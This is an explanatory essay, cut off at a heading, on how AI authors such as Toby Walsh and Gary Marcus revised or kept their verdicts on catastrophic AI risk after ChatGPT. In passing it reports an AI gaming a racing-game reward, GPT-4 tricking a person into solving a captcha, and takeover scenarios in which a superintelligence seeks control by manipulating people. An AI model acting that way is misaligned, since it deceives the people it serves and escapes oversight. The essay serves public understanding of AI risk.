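# How popular AI authors changed, or kept, their verdicts on catastrophic risk after ChatGPT

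## What counts as a changed verdict, and what happened in 2022 and 2023

The worry that artificial intelligence (AI) might outgrow human control is nearly as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) places this passage at the start of a long line of warnings. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking issued another with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Several scientists and entrepreneurs wrote general guides to AI in the years that followed, and most of them told readers not to fear extinction. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, these writers had to decide whether what they had written still held.

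Five of them are the main cases. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote *It's Alive!* (2017), *2062* (2018) and *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022). His books since ChatGPT include *Faking It* (2023), *The Shortest History of AI* (2025) and one about extinction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and then *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* in 2019 and has commented on later events mostly in essays, talks and a newsletter. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute who worked on early learning networks, wrote *The Deep Learning Revolution* (2018) and *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* (2024). Jerry Kaplan,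 a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who has taught at Stanford, wrote *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015), *Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2016) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### The vocabulary of risk

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Catastrophic risk is wider and includes any harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the collapse of institutions, whether or not humanity survives. Humanity would survive an engineered virus that killed fifty million people, so an author can consistently fear such a catastrophe while dismissing the risk of extinction.

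A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network (a mathematical system that learns from data) trained to predict text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. People who expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly usually argue from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system that can do AI research designs a better system, which does the research better still, and so on. Real systems may excel at one task and fail at another that looks much the same, which is commonly called jagged intelligence.

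Misalignment is an AI system pursuing something other than what its makers or users intended. In a small example from Brookings, a Washington think tank, developers rewarded a program for collecting points in a computer racing game, assuming it would learn to win, but it learned to go round in circles picking up points. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm, such as designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. The system may then work exactly as its user wishes, so fixing misalignment would not by itself prevent misuse.

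A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Speakers define it differently, so their figures may not be comparable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is higher, but it could include disasters that humanity survives, so it doesn't mean he considers extinction more likely than Hinton does. Axios adds that inside AI labs, a figure of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

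### Four questions and a rule

A risk verdict is what an author tells readers about catastrophe from AI. It contains answers to four questions, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

1. Capability: can people build smarter-than-human AI, and when?
2. Route: how could it cause catastrophe?
3. Likelihood: how likely is that?
4. Remedy: what should people do about it?

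Suppose a roboticist writes in a 2018 guide that machines will not match people before 2100, and that catastrophe is very unlikely in any event because a machine wants nothing and only carries out what its owner asks. In 2023 she spends a week with a chatbot that astonishes her, and in her next book she brings the date forward by sixty-five years, to 2035. She leaves her estimate of the danger unchanged. This is consistent, because that estimate rested on machines having no wants, and she doesn't think the chatbot's fluent essays gave her any evidence on that point.

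The chance of a catastrophe this century from smarter-than-human AI is the chance that such AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. If the roboticist raises the chance of arrival from 50 to 90 percent but keeps the chance of catastrophe given arrival at one in ten thousand, the total risk rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 11,000. The risk has nearly doubled, but it is still too small to make an author rewrite a chapter. If she had put the chance of catastrophe given arrival at one in five, the same change would have raised the total from 10 percent to 18. How much an impressive machine should change an author's verdict therefore depends on whether the author was reassured because smarter-than-human AI seemed unlikely to arrive or because it seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe if it did.

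Reassurances about AI risk go out of date fastest when they depend on advanced AI being far off. In July 2025 Brookings told policymakers to put more urgent harms ahead of existential risk. Its commentators accepted that misalignment was a real and unsolved problem, but much of their case for waiting was that general intelligence seemed remote. They saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later Axios reported that frontier systems had made "breathtaking leaps" within a year, including in their ability to speed up AI research. That removed a main support of the Brookings argument. The invented roboticist would not have had to retract anything because of these advances, though she might face other objections.

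An author revises a verdict by changing the answer to one of the four questions. Going from "no" to "perhaps" counts, and so does adding a route to catastrophe that the author had earlier ruled out. A darker tone or new arguments for the same answer do not count. Neither does a new subject, since an author who moves from robots to faked videos may hold the same opinions as before. Because the questions are separate, an author can become more alarmed on one without changing the answers to the others.

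### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The release of ChatGPT raised concerns that, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, ranged from misinformation and plagiarism to systems that might use human-like abilities for malign ends. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety rules that would make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories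 also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it was not seeking to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

The worries behind the letter were much broader than its request. Its drafters asked whether people should let machines flood the news with untruth, automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilization. The first footnote lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside a critical paper on language models whose first author, the linguist Emily Bender, would mock talk of extinction two months later. The letter doesn't estimate how likely a loss of control is, so a person could sign it out of worry about propaganda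 and still think extinction absurd. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed early on, Marcus among them, and the count has since reached 31,810. Each signature is good evidence of the signer's view on the remedy, but much weaker evidence of how likely they thought catastrophe was.

Hinton did not sign. He still worked for Google and did not want to criticize it or other companies in public until he had resigned, as Metz reported in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (2023). In March, when CBS News asked him about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable", a remark that Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* repeats. At the start of May he announced his resignation and spoke much more plainly. He told Metz he had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years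 away or even longer, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

Hinton's reasons came from comparing brains with artificial networks. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons. By Hinton's figures, the systems behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any single person. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) collects remarks in which he suggested that the machines may have a much better learning algorithm than people do. Researchers had long objected that artificial networks need vastly more data and energy than a human learner. Hinton answered that a system like GPT-4, once trained, picks up new things very quickly. In Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he also points out that many copies of one model can share whatever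 any of them learns, while a person who knows quantum mechanics can pass it on only by slow and painful teaching.

Hinton named both misuse and misalignment as routes to catastrophe. He expected that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians. He also thought that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon seek more control, since control helps with almost any other goal, and that a system much cleverer than people could get it by manipulating them. He was far less sure about the remedy. He told Metz that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. But he thought it naive to expect a halt, according to Brown, given the competition between companies and between the United States and China, and he had no simple solution.

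He clearly revised his view of AI's capability, and his alarm about the danger followed from that. He seems to have been calm earlier largely because he thought the danger was far off. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American atomic bomb project, on the appeal of a "technically sweet" problem. That answer didn't deny the danger. His accounts of why he left Google vary. Metz wrote that he quit so that he could speak freely, but in an interview about the history of AI at Edinburgh (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), he said that he left because he was old and used the opportunity to warn. He added that he had concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognized the other threats. His emphasis was therefore partly tactical, though nothing in the interview suggests that he changed his mind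 for tactical reasons.

He did sign the next statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Yoshua Bengio, who like Hinton holds a Turing Award, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers explained that they kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they hoped to open up discussion.

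The sentence is so short that a signature is hard to interpret. It doesn't say when or how a catastrophe might happen, and it proposes no measure. Two people could both sign it even if one put the risk at 1 percent and the other at 50 percent, and they disagreed about a pause. A refusal to sign is also ambiguous. Bender, quoted by Goudarzi, complained that the "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract the public from data theft, energy use and the biases of their systems. Someone could fully accept this charge about motive and still think the danger is real.

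By September 2026, estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction were general news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for some four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI firms of "gambling with our lives" in a post that passed 150 million views, as Constantin reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he called the risk from existing models "low", according to the BBC report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), saw such talk as a bid for investment. That charge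 fits Coxon poorly, since by his own account he left two months before his equity would have vested. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to the charge in general, partly by citing a survey of mostly academic researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against attacks on his character but told readers that they did not need to worry about humanity ending by 2030.

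## Toby Walsh: from "don't worry" to a book about extinction

Toby Walsh once advised IT executives to put aside a fear they had picked up from Hollywood, that machines would take over the world and humanity would soon end. CIO used that advice as the headline of its article, *'Don't worry about existential threat AI might pose'*. The longest chapter of Walsh's *God AI*, published in September 2026, is about how humanity might die out. Bill Browne, reviewing it for the Australian site The Point, calls it Walsh's fifth book about AI, but it is the sixth, counting *It's Alive!* (also published as *Android Dreams*) and the four in between.

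Walsh's book about extinction doesn't by itself show that he changed his verdict on the risk. His case is hard to judge because he predicted superhuman AI even in his calmest writings.

### Six arguments against a runaway

Walsh set out much of the reasoning behind his early calm in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a year before the first of these books. He defined a technological singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon passing ours by orders of magnitude. He thought this improbable, but he predicted smarter-than-human machines in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056.

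Walsh first raised a problem with measuring intelligence. If a machine's intelligence doubles every year, a graph of it curves steeply upward, but a graph of its logarithm is a straight line, so whether growth looks explosive depends on the scale. He treated this as a quibble, assumed that some sensible scale exists, and went on to make six arguments.

People who expect a singularity point out that computers run much faster than neurons. Walsh replied that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, which he doubted a higher clock speed could replace. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers that a machine might also form more powerful mental representations than people have, and so think better than they do.

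Second, Walsh disputed the assumption that human intelligence is a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin had taught people that they were less special than they believed, and he saw no reason why progress should accelerate sharply just as machines passed the human level. Defenders of the idea reply that humans are the only creatures able to design new intelligence, so a machine that matched them could do the same. Walsh objected that this assumes without proof that humans are clever enough to build a machine that can start the process. His logic is right, but it doesn't settle whether the human level is a tipping point, and he accepted that there might be one somewhere.

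Walsh considered the third argument one of the strongest. He argued that being good at a task is different from being able to improve how one learns tasks. A machine might learn to understand texts or prove mathematical identities and still be unable to improve its own learning algorithm. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech, but people had made every improvement to deep learning themselves. Humans also struggle to improve how they learn: raw scores on IQ tests have risen only slowly over a century.

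Later events have weakened this argument more than the other five. In an August 2026 interview with the Walsroder Zeitung, *Aufschwung oder Untergang?*, Walsh, himself an AI researcher, said that AI now helps him with proofs and that scientists who don't use it won't be able to compete. A month later, Axios reported that frontier systems had become much better at speeding up AI research. Research on learning algorithms consists largely of tasks such as writing code and proving results, so a machine that gets better at these tasks also helps improve the algorithms. People still direct the research, and none of this establishes exponential growth.

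Fourth, Walsh expected diminishing returns. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 100. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, its intelligence passes 11,000 after fifty generations. If instead the first redesign adds 50 points and every later one adds half as much as the one before, the machine can improve forever and never reach 200. He observed that most AI systems had made easy gains early and then run into difficulty. He also cited Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, who thought that each advance in understanding the mind would demand more specialized knowledge than the last. How reassuring this argument is depends on how fast the gains shrink. Starting from the same 50 points, if each gain were 99 percent of the one before, the limit would be 5,100.

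The last two arguments are about other kinds of limits. The fifth is that intelligence itself may have one. No machine can travel faster than light or predict when a particular atom will decay, and complex systems may have limits too, just as people seem unable to maintain more than 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh conceded that human intelligence need not be anywhere near such a limit, though he saw little reason to assume that the limit lay far above it. The sixth argument comes from computer science. Some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that even exponentially improving machines can't keep up, and no algorithm can solve certain others. Neither argument offers much reassurance about catastrophe, because people face the same limits and a machine could outwit everyone while staying well within them.

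Yampolskiy (2017) replied to all six of Walsh's arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He had published similar arguments a year before Walsh, but he had also weighed the opposing evidence, and he leaned toward expecting a singularity.

Walsh expected people to reach superhuman AI slowly, after programming much of it by hand, and he expected it to change society less than either the optimists or the pessimists predicted. Even if he was right, a slow arrival would give people time to notice and correct mistakes but would not determine what such a machine did once it existed, so he needed a further argument about that.

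### The danger of stupid machines

Walsh discussed AI's risks in interviews and talks about his book *2062*. The announcement for his talk *The end of the world (as we know it)* (Walsh, 2018) explains the book's title as the year by which experts expected machines to be as intelligent as humans. According to DW's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), it is also the year his daughter would reach the age he was when he wrote the book. He told DW that he had written it partly so that people would worry less about films like *Terminator*, in which machines rise up. Machines have no consciousness or desires, he said, and "do only what we tell them to do". He thought people should fear machines' stupidity instead. People were already handing decisions to software that might be racist or sexist, he said, and he foresaw an underclass of unemployable people while a few owners of robots kept the wealth.

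Walsh had the same worry about war, which his 2016 paper had named as a field that "even quite limited AI" would change. He later compared AI to an octopus, whose intelligence is so alien that nobody should put it in charge of a machine gun, and he advised the military to treat AI the same way. An autonomous weapon, which picks its own targets, can kill the wrong people through incompetence decades before anyone builds a superintelligence. Walsh has argued for limits on AI before the United Nations and several governments, and Russia has banned him indefinitely for his advocacy. *Machines Behaving Badly*, which he finished before ChatGPT existed, still focused on the ethics of such present-day systems.

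Walsh was therefore calm both because he thought superhuman machines were decades away and because he thought they would have no desires. He might have had to give up the first belief after 2022, but an impressive chatbot doesn't weaken the second.

Walsh himself pointed to a gap in the second reason. He told DW that "the problem with machines" is that they do exactly what people tell them, and sometimes people haven't thought carefully about what they are asking for. A machine can do harm this way without having any desires. In 2019 he concluded only that careless instructions produce unfair software, but a far more capable machine could carry out an equally careless instruction with far worse results.

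### *Faking It* and the first months of ChatGPT

Walsh gave his first long public response to ChatGPT in May 2023, a few weeks after Hinton left Google. In *Toby Walsh on the Artificial in Artificial Intelligence*, Walsh (2023) told an audience at the Sydney Writers' Festival about *Faking It*, a book on "fake AI and AI fakes" due that October.

Walsh used "fake AI" to mean machines that imitate understanding. He explained that when someone types "ap", a phone suggests "apple" because the word is common, and that a chatbot trained on text from the internet does the same with whole paragraphs. He said of chatbots, "They're saying what's probable, not what's true." He used this explanation to calm people about a famous conversation in which a chatbot urged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Walsh told them that the chatbot had no such desire and was only reflecting the sort of thing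 people write online.

The fakes worried him much more. A program could copy a voice from three seconds of audio. Someone could train a chatbot on Donald Trump's speeches, give it Trump's voice and have it call every voter in the United States. The day before the talk, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon had briefly moved the stock market. Politicians could now also dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. He advised people to consider that anything they had not witnessed in person might be false.

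In discussing superintelligence, Walsh compared brains with computers much as Hinton did. Neurons are slow, the skull limits the size of the brain, and the brain runs on 20 watts, while a computer can have as much speed, memory and power as its owners will pay for. He had once argued that speed alone would never make a dog play chess, but he now counted speed among the reasons why machines could become smarter than people. He was confident that they would match the full range of human abilities before the end of the century, "maybe much quicker than that". This prospect frightened Hinton, but Walsh called it "a cause for celebration" because such machines could help with climate change and cancer. He suspected that clever people worry about clever computers because they overvalue intelligence, when those who hold power are often not the cleverest.

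That is a weak answer to Hinton, because the gap in intelligence between a president and a professor is tiny compared with the one between a person and an ape. Walsh himself had just told the audience that humans came to run the planet because they were the smart ape.

He did not mention the pause letter, then two months old, or call for a halt. He said the problem today was that people gave responsibility to machines that weren't intelligent enough, which is what he had told DW four years earlier. Judging by the talk, *Faking It* changed his subject from biased and badly designed machines to deceptive ones without changing his verdict on extinction.

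### An exception for machines that act

By February 2025, enough people were asking about extinction that Walsh wrote an essay on it, *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity* (Walsh, 2025). He said in the headline that he was not worried, but he admitted that the speed and scale of change had surprised him. Companies were investing nearly a billion US dollars in AI every day, and the heads of several laboratories expected machines to outsmart people before 2030. He gave these dates alongside his own estimate of 2062 without saying outright that he had changed it, though he ended by welcoming the "imminent arrival of smarter artificial intelligence".

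He gave three reasons for staying calm. The first was that intelligence brings wisdom and humility. The second was that superintelligence already exists, since people collectively know how to build a nuclear power station, though no one person does. The third was that competition, under rules that governments set, restrains these collective intelligences, as Apple and Samsung restrain each other.

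The first is hard to believe, because computers already beat people at chess without becoming wise or humble. The comparison with companies is better, but companies consist of people, who need wages, can refuse orders and can go to prison, and regulators rely on all of that. The comparison leaves open whether courts and rivals could restrain a machine that needed no employees. Walsh did respond to Hinton's point that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, offering the counterexample of babies, who control their parents. Parents give way to babies because they love them, so the example helps only if engineers can make machines care about people similarly. Walsh granted that Hinton "has a point" in broad terms.

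Walsh was not greatly concerned about superintelligence "putting agency aside", but agency, the ability to act in the world, did worry him. He had just described how an AI system might attack power grids and financial systems or design a lethal pathogen, and he noted that such scenarios require agency. He found it "especially troubling" that companies like OpenAI were now giving AI this ability. He wrote that it would be very irresponsible to give AI control over critical infrastructure or let it synthesize dangerous DNA. Still, he thought existing safeguards should help against artificial bad actors as well as human ones. Australia, for instance, already makes the operators of critical infrastructure reduce serious risks, and existing controls are meant to stop criminals from ordering harmful DNA by mail.

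Walsh's exception was bigger than his tone suggested. He himself described agents that answer emails and do office work as that year's most fashionable AI product, so he was calm mainly about a kind of AI that the industry was already moving beyond.

*The Shortest History of AI*, which explains the field through six ideas, followed in April. Walsh sounded more unsettled at that year's Sydney Writers' Festival. He predicted disruption on the scale of the Industrial Revolution but much faster, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity*. He also told the audience that "we have to align AI with our values". The novelist Jeanette Winterson, who shared the stage, pointed to Gaza and Ukraine and asked which values he meant.

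### *God AI*

The new book's subtitle is *Boom or Doom?*, and both publishers advertise both outcomes. Penguin Random House, the US publisher, mentions people who predict extinction alongside experts who expect better medicine and faster science. The Australian publisher refers to "clear risks" that powerful AI threatens humanity's existence. Publishers write this copy to sell books, so it is weak evidence of what an author believes.

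Browne's review is better evidence. He reports that Walsh expects AI to become smarter than humans, probably within this lifetime. Walsh describes the brain as three pounds of wrinkled fat that uses about as much energy as a dim light bulb. He sees no reason in principle why meat could think but sand, the raw material of computer chips, could not.

He also gives several reasons why AGI and superintelligence might stay out of reach. One is that bees are intelligent in their way, but nobody imagines they could create something more intelligent than a bee, so he asks why humans should manage the equivalent. This is a more vivid form of his 2016 objection that people may not be clever enough to start an intelligence explosion. Walsh's own examples weaken the analogy. In the 2025 essay he listed chess, reading X-rays and folding proteins as narrow domains in which computers already surpass people,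 and bees have built nothing comparable.

The title echoes the end of Walsh's 2025 essay, where he hoped for "godlike artificial intelligence" that would be immortal, infallible, omniscient and incomprehensible. In Browne's summary of the book, a superintelligence would approach omnipresence, omniscience, incomprehensibility, immortality and omnipotence. This list leaves out infallibility and adds omnipresence and omnipotence. An all-powerful god that can make mistakes is much more frightening, since it could ruin people without meaning to.

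The long chapter on extinction compares AI with other things that could conceivably kill everyone. They include cobalt bombs, theoretical nuclear weapons that would spread long-lasting fallout, and "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Another is a genetic bottleneck, in which a population shrinks so far that it loses the variety it needs and dies out over hundreds of years. The book also covers past mass extinctions, most of which Walsh attributes to climate change. He finds the lessons for AI "disappointingly modest".

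Browne agrees with that conclusion and considers the chapter the weakest in the book. He objects that Walsh asks only what could finish off the species, and so neglects wars, famines and diseases that could kill millions or billions but leave survivors. The chapter covers existential risk but leaves out most catastrophic risk, including the more familiar and pressing dangers. Browne's complaint about emphasis is fair, but he doesn't mention another reason for the meager result. A superintelligence might anticipate what its victims will do next, unlike an asteroid or a volcano, so the fossil record was never likely to reveal much about it. Walsh partly repairs the omission in later chapters, where he points out that AI need not be as smart as a person to bomb a school, take someone's job or report an activist to the secret police.

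Browne also objects that Walsh is inconsistent. Walsh links the fear of extinction to several movements that critics group under the acronym TESCREAL. They include transhumanism, which seeks to enhance humans with technology, effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future. Walsh deals with most of them in a sentence each and describes their followers as "white male geeks". Browne can't see why these people's fears are wrong if Walsh's own are credible. Browne has the stronger argument here. Who holds a belief, and how religiously, may explain why it spread, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could kill everyone. Walsh's book takes the danger seriously, so he needs an argument that separates his fear from theirs.

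The most likely candidate is Walsh's distinction between intelligence and power. He accuses AI's promoters of overrating intelligence and playing down power. He argues that corporations are already superintelligent and more powerful than any individual. Apple, for example, can make an iPhone from scratch, which no single person can do. In 2025 he had used much the same comparison to reassure readers.

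### Five ways to die, with caveats

Walsh applied the distinction later in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the news. In *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, on the Australian Human Rights Institute's site, he ranks five scenarios roughly from least to most probable. He ranks lowest the claim that a superintelligence would kill people in some way they can't foresee. Walsh finds this claim annoying because nobody can test it, and he takes comfort that superintelligence is "still perhaps some distance away". He adds that AI has just solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics and seems to be closing in on others, which might make readers less optimistic.

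Walsh next takes up Bostrom's imaginary machine, which sets out to make paperclips and converts everything, people included, into raw material. He objects that the story wrongly equates intelligence with power. The machine would need planning permission, interest groups would take it to court, and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. These obstacles would stop a machine that declared its plans, but would do much less against one that hid its purpose or manipulated the officials. Hinton had specifically warned of manipulation.

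The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarizes the more probable scenarios, one of which is an engineered pandemic. Walsh cites a Stanford experiment in which researchers designed 16 new viruses with an AI model of genetic sequences and had a mail-order laboratory make them for a couple of hundred thousand dollars. He doubts that such a virus could kill everyone, because one that kills its hosts quickly has less opportunity to spread, and he notes that COVID-19 killed less than 1 percent of humanity. But the first reason wouldn't apply to a virus that spread for weeks before making anyone ill, and 1 percent of humanity is about 80 million people. Walsh's caveat is a reasonable answer to a question about extinction, but it offers almost no comfort about catastrophe, so Browne's complaint about the book applies here too.

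Walsh ranks nuclear war higher still. AI might break into command systems, or generate false intelligence that leads an army to make a disastrous decision. Militaries try to keep nuclear networks off the internet, but Walsh recalls that the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges on a USB drive in 2010. The Free Press Journal also lists social disruption through misinformation among the scenarios, which would put the main worry in *Faking It* at the top of his ranking.

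People could cause pandemics, nuclear war and misinformation by misusing AI, even if the AI had no goals of its own. *God AI* also covers harm that nobody intends. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an extract that Live Science published on 5 December, describes how a poorly thought-out prompt could lead an advanced system to disastrous results. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and as a result his food did too. Walsh had described the same mechanism to DW in 2019, when his example of the damage was prejudiced software.

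### Which answers moved

Walsh has hardly changed his forecast of AI capability. In 2016 he expected superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years, and in 2026 he expects them to arrive probably within this lifetime, which is no earlier. He is now less definite about the date, and the pace of progress has surprised him. But his forecast was already bold when he first made it, so ChatGPT gave him less reason to revise it than it gave Hinton.

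Walsh's view of how AI could cause a catastrophe has changed most. In 2019 he steered readers away from takeover stories and toward bias and unemployment. By February 2025 he accepted that an AI system with agency might attack infrastructure or design a pathogen, and in September 2026 he ranked engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the more probable ways for AI to end humanity. He also came to see careless instructions, which he had always regarded as a source of harm, as a possible cause of disaster.

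Walsh has also moved on likelihood, though it is difficult to say how far. He gives no p(doom). In February 2025 he told readers that they "needn't worry too much", and nineteen months later he published a book that, in Browne's reading, explains why people are right to be concerned. Browne recommends it to anyone "who is not worried enough", so Browne may have stressed its alarming side. In the article from the same month, Walsh still follows alarming scenarios with good news. The book and the article are consistent if he now thinks extinction is unlikely but no longer safe to ignore.

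Walsh's proposed remedy has changed little. In 2019 he wanted governments to regulate technology companies as they had regulated oil, pharmaceuticals and tobacco, and in 2025 he praised the European Union for regulating AI. His one clear addition is a 2025 warning against giving AI systems control of critical infrastructure or the means to make dangerous DNA.

Walsh does not describe a conversion like Hinton's in any of these pieces. His stated reasons are that companies have begun to build machines that act and that progress has come faster than he expected. The first matters more in his case, because he had already allowed for machines cleverer than people. In 2019 he reassured readers that machines do only what people tell them, but admitted that people sometimes give careless instructions. Such instructions can do far more damage when a machine can act on them.

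## Gary Marcus: more fear of catastrophe, little more faith in the machines

Walsh grew more worried once companies began giving AI systems the means to act in the world. Gary Marcus had centered his argument on that danger two years earlier, in March 2023, even though he considered the systems mediocre. Marcus, one of the best-known critics of large language models, has doubted for years that they lead to AGI. Yet since ChatGPT appeared, he has called for pauses and a boycott, and in 2025 he at least tripled his estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

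### Machines nobody should trust

In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that deep learning finds statistical patterns without understanding what the patterns mean. A system can therefore do well in tests and fail absurdly when conditions change slightly. They thought people make this worse by assuming that a machine that does one clever thing also understands everything related to it. They wanted researchers to give machines common sense, including explicit knowledge of time, space and causality, and to combine it with learning from data.

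They made fun of the idea of a robot takeover, advising anyone who feared an attack to close the door, because the robots of the day had great trouble with doorknobs. They also observed that machines had shown no interest in fighting people over territory or possessions, and that programs that became far better at Go had not become curious about anything beyond the board. They worried instead that people would give responsibility to machines that understood so little. The point about doorknobs could reassure readers only until robots improved, but Marcus still makes a version of the point about motives.

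By 2021 he was applying the same criticism to language models. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said people should stop giving all their attention to models like OpenAI's GPT-3, because they were not the way to general or trustworthy AI. He predicted nobody would ever solve their tendency to produce toxic language. But he took general AI itself seriously. Hendrix's *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as writing that it would carry such "vast responsibility" that it must be like stainless steel, stronger and more reliable than any of its ingredients.

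### AI risk without AGI

In late March 2023 Marcus shared Hinton's new worries on Twitter and added a thought experiment about a 1 percent risk. People were surprised and began to speculate publicly about what he believed. He replied in an essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, that his beliefs "have not in fact changed". He still agreed with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

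He explained that people were confusing two dangers. The first, AGI risk, was that superintelligent machines would escape human control, perhaps after rapidly improving themselves, and he did not consider it immediate. In the near term he feared what he called MAI risk, for "mediocre AI", which came from unreliable software with huge numbers of users and wide access to other systems. He wrote that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access, giving the example that one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

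Marcus thought companies were already providing the access. One of them, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate nearly any software tool. OpenAI had also observed a model tricking a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The European police agency Europol had warned that criminals could use language models for more convincing fraud, for propaganda and for help with financing terrorism. Marcus argued that terrorists with such tools might set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than COVID-19, and that "many, many people could die", though perhaps not everyone. He said nobody had any idea how likely this was, and that his 1 percent had only been part of the thought experiment.

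His opinion of the technology had stayed the same, but he now had an account of how language models might lead to nuclear war and pandemics, which are far bigger harms than the failures that mainly occupied him and Davis in 2019. So his view of how AI could lead to catastrophe had changed, even if he didn't see this as a change of belief. He said circumstances had changed, since language models had posed little problem as laboratory curiosities, but criminals now knew about them and companies were connecting them to the outside world.

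Marcus signed the pause letter that week. In April he called for a global nonprofit body to regulate AI, in a talk titled *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023). In May he told Calcalist (2023) that he expected "all kinds of alarming scenarios", including stock market crashes and deaths from false medical advice. Later that month he testified to the US Senate alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and argued for a national or international agency to govern AI, an idea Altman backed.

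Marcus did not sign the extinction statement, though Altman did. In an AFP interview that the Taipei Times carried in June, he said, "I'm not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now," because he found the scenarios too vague. He did offer a fairly concrete scenario for a lesser catastrophe, in which someone uses AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates into nuclear war. He also asked why the signatories who were building the technology were working on it at all if they believed in the danger.

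Signing only the pause letter was consistent, since what worried him was the companies' poor control over their systems.

### *Taming Silicon Valley*

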